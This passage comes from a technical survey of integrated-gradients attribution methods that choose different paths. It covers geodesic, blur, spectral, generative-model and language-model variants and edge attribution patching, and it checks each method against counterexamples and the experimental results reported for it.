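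In the other direction, the proof assumes that a feature with a positive total score must contribute positively all along the path. This is false in the backtracking example, where x₁ gains 2 and then loses 1. The revision adds that the theorem holds under "mild regularity conditions", but it keeps both claims and the same proof. Regularity conditions on the model can't make the theorem true, because both counterexamples are linear functions. Requiring a smooth path doesn't rule out the backtracking example either, because that path can be smooth if it slows to a stop at each corner.

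The absolute scores do add up to the change in output if the output rises overall and no feature's contribution is negative at any point on the path. The quantity ℓ that Guided IG tries to minimise is better suited to finding such paths than geodesic length, because it takes the absolute value of each feature's contribution separately. Geodesic length sums the contributions first, so a gain and a loss at the same point on the path cancel.

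The axiom is also a doubtful requirement. In the function x₁ − x₂, the second feature lowers the output, and a method that avoids giving it a negative score hides this.

### Searching a graph of nearby points

To approximate a geodesic for a small model, Salek and Enguehard use a graph:

1. Collect points from the data, or generate them between the baseline and the input.
2. Link each point, including the baseline and the input, to its nearest neighbours by ordinary distance.
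3. Give each link a length equal to its ordinary length times the average norm of the gradient along it.
4. Find the shortest route from baseline to input with a standard algorithm such as Dijkstra's.
5. Integrate the gradients along the links of that route.

If the graph has disconnected parts, the method joins them at their closest points. With five neighbours per point and ten gradients per link, it computes 50 gradients per point, as many as IG with 50 steps. The route search requires additional computation, which can grow with the square of the number of points.

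The length in the third step is not the one in the definition. It counts the steepness of the region that a link crosses, whichever way the link runs, and is always at least as large as the change in output. The two lengths rank the paths for R very differently:

| Path from (0, 0) to (3, −2) | Scores | Length by change in output | Length by gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | (3, −2) | 1 | 5.10 |
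| x₁ first, then x₂ | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Straight to (0.3, 0.3), then straight to (3, −2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

The paper says that geodesics avoid regions with large gradients, which is true of the gradient-norm length but not of the paper's own metric. The graph search removes the large opposite scores in the half-moons example because the gradient-norm length favours paths that cross the boundary at right angles. On a curved boundary, however, paths that cross in different places can be equally short and give different scores.

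The paper justifies straight links by assuming that the gradient changes at a limited rate. ReLU networks, including the one in the half-moons example, break this assumption because their gradients jump.

The printed formula for the scores contains an error. It adds the average gradients on all the links and multiplies the sum by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the feature's total change. For f(x) = x and a route from 0 to 1 with two links, the formula gives a score of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, although the output changes by only 1. The code in tint, Enguehard's library of attribution methods, multiplies each link's average gradient by the feature's change over that link, then adds the products. This gives the correct score of 1, and completeness holds apart from numerical error.

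The paper also suggests speeding up the search with the A\* algorithm, using ordinary distance to estimate how much of the route remains. That estimate can be too high in flat regions, which can make A\* miss the shortest route. tint defines this estimate but doesn't pass it to the search.

### Bending the straight line for images

An image classifier would need too many points for a graph search. For images, Salek and Enguehard start from points γₖ⁰ on the straight line and look for nearby points γₖ that minimise an energy. According to their description, it should be

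E = Σₖ (‖γₖ − γₖ⁰‖ + β‖∇f(γₖ)‖).

In the paper's description, the distance term keeps the path near the straight line and the gradient term pushes it away from steep regions. But the printed energy has a minus sign in front of β, so minimising it with a positive β would pull the path towards steep regions. The Geodesic IG code in tint covers only the graph search, so it doesn't show which sign the image experiments used.

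Even with a plus sign, the energy is not a path length, because it ignores the distance and direction between consecutive points. The revised paper acknowledges this. The energy could also cause a numerical error. For R, it pushes points out of the only region where the output changes, so both scores would be zero if the software computed gradients only at those points.

The search uses stochastic variational inference. It fits a normal distribution to each point's deviation from the straight line, so that paths with low energy are likely. The ends of the path can drift from the baseline and the input, so the search also penalizes movement in the first and last 10% of the path. Any remaining drift changes the total that the scores should add up to.

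The paper's leading example is a photograph of black jets with a black baseline. IG gives the jets little credit because their pixels hardly differ from the baseline, while Geodesic IG highlights them. A path can give a black pixel a nonzero score by brightening it and then darkening it again, if the pixel interacts with others that change in the meantime. But for the darkness detector 1 − x, every path from black back to black gives zero. Geodesic IG can therefore miss the importance of a black pixel, and any credit it does give depends on the path's detour away from black.

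### What the experiments support

For the half-moons, Salek and Enguehard generated 10,000 points at each of several noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.65. They ranked the points by the sum of their absolute scores, took the top half and recorded the share that the network assigned to the upper crescent, which they call purity. Each average purity in the table is their reported area divided by the width of the noise range.

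| Method | Reported area | Average purity |
|---|---|---|
| Geodesic IG, graph search | 0.531 | 0.89 |
| Occlusion, which removes features directly | 0.520 | 0.87 |
| Geodesic IG, energy search | 0.504 | 0.84 |
| IG | 0.487 | 0.81 |
| Enhanced IG | 0.470 | 0.78 |
| Guided IG | 0.361 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.299 | 0.50 |

The most informative comparison is with Enhanced IG (Jha et al., 2020), which also searches a nearest-neighbour graph but measures links by ordinary distance. Replacing that distance with the gradient-norm length raises average purity from 0.78 to 0.89, which suggests that this length reduces cancellation.

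Purity doesn't measure whether the scores are divided correctly between the features, though. A method that always gave the entire change in output to the horizontal coordinate would rank the points by the network's own output and get nearly perfect purity.

The image experiment used 100 photographs from Pascal VOC 2012, a collection of labelled images, with a ConvNeXt classifier and a black baseline. The researchers masked between 1% and 65% of the features, starting with those that had the largest absolute scores. Comprehensiveness measures how far the predicted probability falls, and the log-odds score measures a similar loss of evidence, so higher values are better for both.

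| Method | Comprehensiveness | Log-odds score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic IG, energy search | 0.27 | 1.44 | about 840 |
| IG | 0.21 | 1.25 | about 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 1.28 | less than 1 |
| Guided IG | 0.20 | 1.18 | about 5 |
| Random scores | 0.16 | 0.86 | – |

On comprehensiveness, Geodesic IG's lead over random scores is about twice that of IG, but the 100 images took 23 hours on one graphics processor. Salek and Enguehard argue that the improvement is large enough to be statistically meaningful, but they give no confidence intervals, and an average improvement doesn't show how much results vary between images. They also didn't tune β or the learning rate, so better settings might improve the result. Because the energy isn't a path length and its sign is unclear, the experiment doesn't show that shorter paths caused the improvement. Comparing the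 method with random detours of the same size would help to test whether they did.

*FRInGe* provides an outside test of Geodesic IG on ImageNet, using a deletion score for which lower is better. Geodesic IG scored 0.135 on ResNet-18 and 0.216 on Inception-v3, compared with 0.178 and 0.271 for IG. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image and doesn't need to search for a path, did better still, with 0.122 and 0.206.

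These results partly support Geodesic IG as a practical way to choose a path, but they don't support the claim that its path is uniquely correct. Like other adaptive path methods, Geodesic IG keeps completeness when the integration is exact but can lose linearity, although the paper says it keeps all the axioms of IG.

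## Paths that stay close to realistic inputs

Halfway along the straight line from a black baseline to a photograph, the classifier receives the photograph at half its brightness. Near the baseline, the image is so dark that a person would see nothing. Training data contain few images like these, and many researchers doubt that gradients there are a good guide to how a model treats real photographs. Lei, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Denoising Diffusion Path* that images partway along the path often leave the distribution of the training data, and that this makes attributions noisier. The paths in this section are mostly based on the structure of the data, unlike the path in Geodesic IG, which is based on the model's output.

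### The objection and the reply

Researchers usually state the objection in terms of the data manifold, the thin, curved region that realistic inputs are thought to occupy in the space of possible pixel values. The reply is that a model's response to inputs outside this region is still part of its behaviour. Dimming is also a mild change. In the 2016 experiment by Sundararajan and colleagues, the classifier still recognised most photographs at a fifth of full brightness.

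Critics of the straight-line path must show that gradients at unrealistic points make the scores worse, which requires changing the path while keeping the baseline fixed. Its defenders need evidence that the model's response to half-dark images predicts something users care about, such as how the output changes when someone covers the object.

A realistic path would not settle the dispute anyway. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels have equal values in every real image, and that a model computes

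f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂).

On real images the second term is zero, so the model's output equals x₁. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along x₁ = x₂ stays on the data, but it still gives scores of 6 for x₁ and −5 for x₂. This happens because a partial derivative measures the effect of changing one pixel alone, which here always moves the input off the data. The path determines where the gradients are computed, but each gradient still includes the model's response to unrealistic changes.

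The tangent space at an image contains the directions in which one can move slightly and stay on the manifold. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023) found that attributions tend to look more sensible to people the more closely they align with this space. But an attribution can look sensible without being faithful to the model. In the example, the part of (6, −5) that lies along the data is (0.5, 0.5), which looks tidy but doesn't show how much the model's output would change if the two pixels ever differed.

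The 2022 version of the paper also reports that IG was better aligned than the plain gradient on all six datasets tested. The plain gradient comes from the real image, while IG uses dimmed versions of it, so passing through unrealistic images evidently doesn't ruin the alignment.

### Blur IG

Some methods reveal the image in a fixed order and need no second model. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan introduced Blur IG in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020). Its path starts at a heavily blurred copy of the input and gradually sharpens it. At blur width σ, the pixel in row m and column n has the value

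γ(σ)[m, n] = Σ w(k, l) × x[m − k, n − l],

where the sum runs over displacements k and l, and the weights w(k, l) are proportional to exp(−(k² + l²)/(2σ²)) and add up to 1. The score of the pixel is the integral of its partial derivative times the change in its value as σ falls to zero. (The kernel printed in *Manifold Integrated Gradients* depends on the pixel's own position instead of the displacement, which must be a slip.)

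Each pixel in the resulting attribution has its own integral, and by completeness these integrals sum to the model's output for the image minus its output for the blurred copy. This conflicts with Sarpong and Commey's statement that the attribution is no longer additive over pixels.

The Blur IG path is not monotone. For example, a black pixel at the centre of a thin white ring on a black background is almost black under very heavy blur. It brightens as the blur narrows, is brightest when σ is about 0.7 times the ring's radius, and then darkens again. Like Geodesic IG, Blur IG can therefore give a nonzero attribution to a pixel that has nearly the same value at both ends of the path.

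### Spectral IG

Spectral IG, from *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, keeps an ordinary baseline and changes the order in which the difference x − x′ appears. It treats each colour channel of this difference as a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

x − x′ = Σₖ σₖ uₖvₖᵀ.

Each pattern is a column profile uₖ multiplied by a row profile vₖ, and the singular value σₖ is its strength, with σ₁ the largest. The path is

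γ(α) = x′ + Σₖ φₖ(α) σₖ uₖvₖᵀ,

where φₖ(α) = (α − sₖ)/ω, limited to the range from 0 to 1, and sₖ = (1 − ω)(1 − σₖ/σ₁).

With the default overlap ω = 0.4, the strongest pattern enters between α = 0 and 0.4, a pattern half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest between 0.6 and 1. At ω = 1, all the patterns enter together and the method becomes IG. The path does not depend on the classifier, so the method still satisfies linearity.

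The paper justifies the order with a theorem that, among matrices of rank k, the sum of the k strongest patterns is the best approximation in squared error. It adds that the theorem justifies how the path is built, not the faithfulness of the scores. A pattern's strength also differs from its coarseness. A horizontal line of 100 bright pixels is a single pattern of strength 10, while an equally thin diagonal line of 100 bright pixels consists of 100 patterns of strength 1.

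The order can also shift credit to features that change late in the path. Suppose an image differs from its black baseline in only two pixels, in different rows and columns, with values of 1 and 0.5, and the model multiplies these values. IG gives each pixel a score of 0.25. Spectral IG gives 0.016 to the brighter pixel and 0.484 to the fainter one, because the fainter pixel changes mostly after the brighter one has reached its full value.

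The paper compared ten attribution methods on three sets of images. The table shows DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, for six of these methods on ImageNet. Enhanced IG and Manifold IG, described below, use generative models.

| DiffID on ImageNet | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Enhanced IG | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.191 |
| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
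| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Blur IG roughly doubles IG's score on ResNet-18, but it starts from a different baseline. In the test of baselines described earlier, plain IG scored 0.304 with a blurred baseline, so most of Blur IG's advantage there probably comes from the baseline and little from the gradual sharpening. In the same test, Guided IG scored slightly higher than Spectral IG with a mean baseline (0.332 against 0.325).

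Spectral IG beat Blur IG in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and network. It also led in a test that involved retraining a network after removing the top-ranked pixels. It takes 1.21 seconds per image, only 16% longer than IG, which takes 1.05 seconds.

The reason for these gains is less clear. The paper also reports results for other ways of ordering the difference from coarse to fine. The most literal of these, a path that adds smooth waves from the lowest frequency to the highest, averaged 0.273 over the nine combinations. That is slightly below IG's average of 0.288, while Spectral IG averaged about 0.405. So something about the singular patterns helps, but revealing coarse structure first can't be the whole explanation.

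On ResNet-18, the ImageNet score falls from 0.342 to 0.230 when the overlap setting ω rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The paper suggests that the path has become too much like a straight line, but the path changes gradually with ω, so such a sudden drop is hard to understand. On text, strict ordering did worse than IG in three of four tests.

### Paths through a latent space

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. If the VAE has learned its data well, most codes should decode to plausible images, and so should the points along a path through the latent space.

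Enhanced IG, in the version used for images, encodes the baseline and the input as z′ and z and draws a straight line between the codes. With g for the decoder, the path is

γ(t) = g(z′ + t(z − z′)).

The scores come from the usual path integral over the decoded images. The main cost is training the VAE.

Manifold IG bends the line. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* measures the length of a latent path by how much the decoded image changes along it, and looks for the shortest path. With T + 1 codes z₀, …, z_T along the path, it minimises

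E = (T/2) × Σₖ ‖g(zₖ₊₁) − g(zₖ)‖²,

keeping the two ends fixed. The search begins with Enhanced IG's straight line and adjusts the codes by gradient descent for up to 300 rounds, each of which needs derivatives of the decoder at every intermediate point. The length depends on the pictures and not on the classifier's output, unlike the length in Geodesic IG.

The objective partly works against its purpose, because the shortest route between two images, measured by pixel changes, is the straight line of ordinary IG. The path avoids half-faded photographs only because the decoder can't produce them. If it could produce them all, Manifold IG would reduce to IG. The baseline makes this worse, because a black image isn't realistic either. The researchers had to add black and white images to the VAE's training data so that it could reproduce them.

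They trained VAEs on photographs of pets and flowers for 150 epochs. Each VAE compressed an image of 110,592 values into a code of 9,216. They then trained the classifiers on the VAEs' reconstructions of the photographs.

| Photographs of pets | IG | Blur IG | IG averaged over noisy copies | Manifold IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in scores after a small change in input | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
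| Infidelity | 7.65 | 6.41 | 4.30 | 1.86 |

Lower values are better in both rows. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the output change that the scores predict and the actual change when the input is perturbed. The results for flowers were in the same order.

The researchers also altered images so that IG's map would resemble the map of an unrelated picture. On pet images, the similarity between the maps before and after the attack (1 means identical) was 0.86 to 0.91 for Manifold IG and 0.36 to 0.48 for IG.

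These attacks targeted IG, and the paper acknowledges that new ones could target Manifold IG. The encoder may also account for much of the stability, since a VAE tends to discard small perturbations before the path begins. Testing Enhanced IG the same way would have helped separate the VAE's contribution from the geodesic's, but the results tables don't include it.

In the Spectral IG comparison, neither latent method differed much from IG. This is weak evidence against geodesics because the comparison used only two rounds of the geodesic search, so the path is unlikely to have moved far from Enhanced IG's line.

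Guided IG moves the features with the smallest gradients first. In *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) argue that it still produces unrealistic images when it works on pixels. Their method, Manifold-Aligned Guided IG, applies the same rule to the latent codes of a pre-trained VAE and decodes each step into an image. Users who have a suitable VAE don't need to train anything, but the steps must run one after another, and each requires the decoder as well as the classifier.

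In latent space, the rule first selects latent numbers with small gradients, rather than pixels with small gradients. If one latent number brightens two pixels that have equal and opposite effects on the output, its gradient is zero and the rule selects it early. The two pixels can still receive large scores of opposite sign, which Guided IG was designed to prevent. Like Guided IG, the method loses linearity.

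### What the generative model adds to the explanation

A latent path ends at the reconstruction of the input, which is never exactly the same as the input, so the scores add up to the change in output between two reconstructions.

If a VAE's reconstruction omits a feature that the model relies on, the attribution misses that feature too. In the earlier scan model, x₁ + 5x₂, x₁ indicates a tumour and x₂ a scanner's mark. Suppose the VAE reproduces tumours but smooths away the small mark, so that it reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0). With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are (1, 0). They sum to the change in output along the decoded path, but the model's output for the real scan is 6, 5 of which comes from the mark. When a classifier relies on a spurious feature, that feature is often a faint detail like this one. Comparing the model's outputs for the input and its reconstruction would reveal the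 problem, and takes only one extra run.

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* avoids the mismatch by training the classifier on reconstructions. The scores then explain that classifier, so the method doesn't help explain a model already in use. In their experiments in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) instead replace the last point of the path with the real input. Completeness then holds for the real input apart from numerical error. But the path crosses the whole reconstruction error in one step, and the average of only two gradients approximates the integral over that step.

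Even with perfect reconstructions, two equally good generative models can produce different paths, and therefore different scores for the same classifier and image. Repeating the explanation with a second generative model would show how much the scores depend on the choice of model, but it doubles the part of the work that takes the most computation.

### Paths from diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. The denoising diffusion path uses such a model, steered by a classifier, to produce the images at which it takes gradients. Lei and colleagues released no code, but Kavak and Wachinger read the published algorithm and raised two problems with it.

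Ordinary diffusion starts each step from the current noisy image. The denoising diffusion path instead centres every step on the model's denoised version of the input, with a growing pull from the classifier's gradient, so nothing guarantees that the path ends at the input. The algorithm then returns the plain average of the gradients,

(1/T) × Σₜ ∇f(xₜ),

without multiplying them by how far each pixel moved. For f(x) = x, the result is 1 whatever the baseline and the input. Between 0 and 0.5 the output rises by only 0.5, so completeness fails. The method is closer to SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy images than to a path method.

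Diffusion IG (Kim, Lee and Choi, 2026) needs more training. It requires a pre-trained VAE and a diffusion model that generates whole paths in the VAE's latent space. The training paths come from a random process called stick-breaking, which breaks a stick of length 1 into random pieces for each latent number and uses the pieces as that number's successive steps. Two more networks, trained separately for each combination of dataset and classifier, steer generation towards better paths. The method generates several paths and averages their scores.

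One of the steering networks learns to predict almost exactly the DiffID score used to evaluate the method, yet steering contributes little. According to Kavak and Wachinger, switching it off in Diffusion IG's experiments preserved 96% to 99% of the best DiffID. On pets with VGG-16, for example, the score fell only from 0.639 to 0.633. Averaging more paths helped much more than steering, and it clearly beat choosing the single path that the steering networks rated best. Random stick-breaking paths, without any diffusion model, might do about as well.

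The original objection also applies to diffusion paths that follow the generator from noise to image, because most of the points along them are noisy pictures. The diffusion model was trained on such pictures, but a classifier trained on clean photographs was not.

### Separating the path from its starting point

Paths of this kind differ from IG with a black baseline in two ways: they bend, and they begin at noise. Kavak and Wachinger varied these one at a time, using a diffusion model and a flow model, a related kind of generator that produces straighter paths. They ran each generator backwards from a photograph to find the noise image that would produce it. The experiments covered three image collections, a convolutional network, a transformer and nine measures, with 48 tests per comparison.

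| First option against second option | Flow model: first better / second better / no clear difference | Diffusion model: first better / second better / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line against generated path, same endpoints | 10 / 13 / 25 | 33 / 3 / 12 |
| Noise found for another image against noise found for this one, both with straight lines | 16 / 4 / 28 | 17 / 3 / 28 |
| Fresh random noise with a straight line against the full generated path | 23 / 5 / 20 | 40 / 0 / 8 |

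Straightening the path clearly improved the results for the diffusion model, but the flow model's results were closer to a draw. With the flow model, the curved path did better in all six tests on one measure of faithfulness, while the straight line did better in all six on whether the scores change when a different class is explained. The nine measures overlap, so their results aren't independent. Still, a method that needs a large generator should do better than a draw against a straight line. Ordinary random noise also did at least as well as the generated path in 43 of 48 tests with the flow model and in all 48 with the diffusion model.

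Theory also suggests that flows will help little. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, which takes its paths from a flow model, aims for the flow that carries noise to images with the least total kinetic energy. In the exact solution, every point travels in a straight line at constant speed. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that a perfectly trained flow would give the same scores as IG from a noise baseline matched to the image. Any curve in practice is approximation error, and the second row of the table suggests that matching the baseline to the image doesn't help either.

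Kavak and Wachinger did not test the VAE methods, so nobody has yet separated the effect of the curve from that of the decoder in Manifold IG or its guided version.

### Reveal-IG

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) introduces Reveal-IG, which replaces the path of images with a path of probability distributions. The distribution starts broad, containing almost no information about the input, and then narrows around it. Each feature's score is its share of the resulting change in the model's expected output.

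For images, every pixel value is an independent normal variable with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. In units where the training data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the path runs from μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1 to μᵢ = xᵢ and σᵢ = 0.25. With G for the expected output, the score of pixel i is

Aᵢ = ∫ (∂G/∂μᵢ × dμᵢ + ∂G/∂σᵢ × dσᵢ).

Murphy and Shrestha write the second term with the logarithm of the variance, which gives the same integral.

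Completeness applies to G, not to f. For f(x) = x² and an input of 1, the expected output G is μ² + σ², which starts at 1 and ends at 1.0625. The score is therefore 0.0625, although f rises by 1 between 0 and the input.

Murphy and Shrestha motivate the method with a test that illustrates the dispute about unrealistic points. They placed a small bump in a function of two variables, far from the input (1, 1), and moved it around a circle centred on the baseline. IG's scores changed sharply as the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to the input, even though the function near the input stayed the same. They call such effects shadows and consider them artefacts. Someone who cares about all of the model's behaviour could reply that the bump is a real part of the function. Reveal-IG weakens the shadow by averaging over a wide area at the start, but doesn't remove it.

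On 1,000 ImageNet images, Reveal-IG did best where the sign of a score matters. When insertion and deletion used only pixels with positive scores, Reveal-IG's difference between the two was 0.234 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.104 for Guided IG, 0.085 for Blur IG and 0.076 for IG. On a vision transformer, Reveal-IG's difference was 0.495, followed by Blur IG's at 0.269. When the ranking ignored signs, Blur IG was slightly ahead of Reveal-IG on ResNet-50, at 0.199 against 0.196. A third test measured the correlation between the summed scores of random groups of pixels and the effect of removing them. Reveal-IG's correlation of 0.080 was more than double the next best result but still close to zero.

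For images, Reveal-IG's score is the average of ordinary path-method scores over many noise baselines. The software draws samples as μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ, where ε is random noise. If ε stays fixed while μ and σ change along the path, the sample moves from the pure noise image ε to the input plus a quarter of that noise. By the chain rule, the two terms in the formula for Aᵢ combine into the pixel's partial derivative times its movement along the sample's path. The path for each ε is a straight line if the mean and the standard deviation change at matching rates.

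That makes Reveal-IG similar to the simplest method in Kavak and Wachinger's experiments, which averages IG over 16 random noise baselines. The noise-baseline method had an average insertion score of 0.458 and a deletion score of 0.090, compared with 0.277 and 0.264 for IG from black. Murphy and Shrestha compared Reveal-IG with Expected Gradients and SmoothGrad, but not with IG from noise baselines, so we can't tell from their results whether revealing the image gradually improves on those baselines. Their samples aren't realistic images either, because independent noise in every pixel looks like television static.

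The version for tabular data differs more from IG. It draws each feature from values in the training set, with weights exp(−(zᵢ − xᵢ)²/τᵢ) that favour values close to the input's, and lowers τᵢ along the path. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for decision trees. Because it draws each feature independently, it can combine real values that never occur together.

On three regression datasets, this version's scores changed less than IG's when the input changed slightly. In a test of whether scores predict the direction of change, it beat IG on two datasets and lost on the third. KernelSHAP, a standard approximation of Shapley values, beat both on all three. Explaining an image takes about 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.165 seconds for IG. On the bike-rental data, Reveal-IG takes about 1.5 seconds per prediction, while IG and KernelSHAP take one to three milliseconds.

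## Paths through the embeddings and activations of language models

In a language model, IG can follow a straight line between word embeddings, as it does between images. A word's score is then the sum of the scores for each number in its embedding. But a point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and a padding symbol usually matches no word, unlike a dimmed photograph, which is still an image. The all-zero embedding commonly used as the baseline isn't a real input either.

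### Stepping through the vocabulary

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the line with a path that stays near real words. To build a path of m steps for one word, Discretized IG repeats the following:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of the current word in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor. One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest correction in the next step, and the other picks the one with the most coordinates already in range.
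3. Keep each coordinate of the anchor that lies between the word and the baseline. Replace every other coordinate with a value 1/m of the way from the word to the baseline.
4. Add the corrected point to the path and continue from the anchor.

For a word at (4, 2), a baseline at (0, 0) and ten steps, the correction moves an anchor at (3, 5) to (3, 1.8). This keeps the path monotone, but the path no longer passes through the real word's embedding. The path depends on the vocabulary's embeddings and not on the output being explained, so linearity holds for different outputs of one model.

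Sanyal and Ren tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019, on classifying film reviews from three collections as positive or negative. They report that Discretized IG beat IG and three other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection. People also ranked its explanations above IG's in a study with 50 sentences from each of two collections.

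Closeness to real words explains less of this improvement than the design suggests. When the researchers drew anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, DistilBERT still showed about 90% of the improvement over IG on one dataset and 65% on another. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between closeness to words and the main test score averaged only 0.32, and each correlation was based on just three methods. Adding steps makes the path longer instead of sampling it more finely. Going from 10 to 300 steps raised the method's completeness error from 2% to 11%, while IG's fell from 8% to under 1%.

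### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objected that blending all the words with the baseline at once can change the meaning of the sentence. Sequential IG handles one word at a time and keeps the others fixed. It integrates the gradients along a straight line from the embedding of a baseline token to the word's real embedding. Enguehard recommends using the "mask" token as the baseline, because these models learn it during training as a stand-in for hidden words.

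The table shows comprehensiveness on one of the collections. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability after removing the top 20% of words, and higher values are better.

| Method | BERT, padding | BERT, mask | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | RoBERTa, padding | RoBERTa, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.227 | 0.405 |
| Discretized IG | 0.292 | 0.287 | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.249 | 0.263 |
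| Sequential IG | 0.393 | 0.392 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.398 | 0.440 |

With the padding baseline, Discretized IG's path improves on IG by 0.02 to 0.06. Using the mask token as the baseline instead improves IG by 0.11 to 0.19. Plain IG then beats Discretized IG on this measure in all nine combinations of model and collection, so the 2021 result depended on a poor baseline.

Sequential IG beats IG in seven of the nine, but its path has almost nothing to do with that. Only one word moves, so by completeness the scores of its embedding numbers add up to

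f(sentence) − f(sentence with that word masked).

This total is the same for every path. Enguehard then divides all the scores by a common factor, which doesn't change their ranking. Sequential IG therefore ranks words, up to numerical error, by how much the output changes when a mask replaces each one. The same ranking can be computed without gradients by running the model once on the original sentence and once with each word masked. For a 25-word sentence, that takes 26 runs instead of 1,250 gradients at 50 steps per word. Enguehard's scores for 2,000 longer reviews took about five days to compute for BERT.

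Masking words separately can also underrate words with similar meanings. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", removing either may barely change the prediction, leaving both words with scores close to zero. The word scores need not sum to the total change in output. For BERT, the average gap between the two was 4.82, compared with 0.30 for IG.

Neither Sanyal and Ren nor Enguehard tested a generative model, so their rankings may not carry over to current generative models, which usually have no mask token. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) extended the use of paths near real words to question answering and reported better results than existing methods on almost all their measures. Most recent work on paths in language models instead aims to score the parts inside the model.

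### Circuits and activation patching

Current language models are transformers, which consist of many layers of attention heads and MLPs. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLPs are small networks that process each position separately. Each of these components can use the outputs of all earlier ones, and researchers call each connection an edge. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with about 117 million parameters, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a small set of edges that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on one task.

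Activation patching tests an edge directly. It uses a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and a corrupted one with a different correct answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but gives one edge its value from the corrupted prompt, then records how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" falls. Each edge requires a separate run.

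*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses gradients to estimate all the effects together. For an edge from component u to component v, with clean output z_u and corrupted output z′_u, edge attribution patching (EAP) computes

(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L,

where L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇_v L is its gradient with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough for the whole model. The method then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

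Edge attribution patching (EAP) is gradient times input with the corrupted prompt as the baseline, so it too misses an edge's effect wherever the gradient on the clean prompt is zero. Every EAP score is zero when the loss is the KL divergence, a popular choice that measures how far the patched model's predicted probabilities are from the original ones. The divergence is zero without a patch and can't be negative, so the clean prompt is a minimum, where all the gradients are zero.

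Even where the gradient isn't zero, it can change on the way to the corrupted value. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) write the leading error for a change δ in one component as ½ δᵀHδ, where the matrix H of second derivatives describes how the gradient changes. They found that the curvature from the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature and almost unrelated to it, so corrections based on the component alone don't work. Adding the missing term for the whole network reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B when they split the change into five steps.

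Zhang and Wang also compare their correction with IG applied to a single component. Completeness again makes the component's total score equal the effect of patching it, whatever the path. Patching gives this score exactly in one forward run, so a correction that takes one forward and two backward runs is worthwhile only if those runs cover many components at once.

### EAP-IG averages the gradient between two prompts

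In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) keep EAP's formula but replace the clean gradient with an average. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in m equal steps (they use m = 5), runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients at v. The gradient of the KL divergence is generally not zero at the blends, so EAP-IG can use that loss too.

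EAP-IG's scores for internal edges aren't true path integrals, because internal activations don't move in a straight line when the embeddings do. Suppose a prompt moves from x = 0 to x = 1, an internal activation is u = x², and the loss is u². The loss rises by 1. EAP-IG multiplies the change in u, which is 1, by the average of the gradient 2u = 2x² over the steps. This gives 2/3 even with infinitely many steps, so completeness fails.

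Hanna and colleagues judged the circuits by faithfulness. They ran the clean prompt with corrupted values on every edge outside the circuit, and rescaled the result so that 1 means the full model's performance and 0 means its performance on the corrupted prompt. They used six tasks on GPT-2 small:

- In indirect object identification (IOI), the prompt mentions Mary and John and then describes John giving something away, and the model must name Mary as the recipient. EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from activation patching exceeded 0.8.
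- On naming the country of a capital city, EAP-IG led EAP by at least 0.2 at every circuit size.
- On choosing a year later than a given one, it led by about 0.1 for small circuits.
- On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed a crucial edge from the embeddings to the first MLP.
- On naming the category of a word, such as "gems" for "diamonds", EAP's circuit was only half faithful at 2,000 edges. EAP-IG with the KL divergence was fully faithful.
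- On a test of gender stereotypes, the two methods were close, and both did somewhat worse than activation patching for circuits of up to 500 edges.

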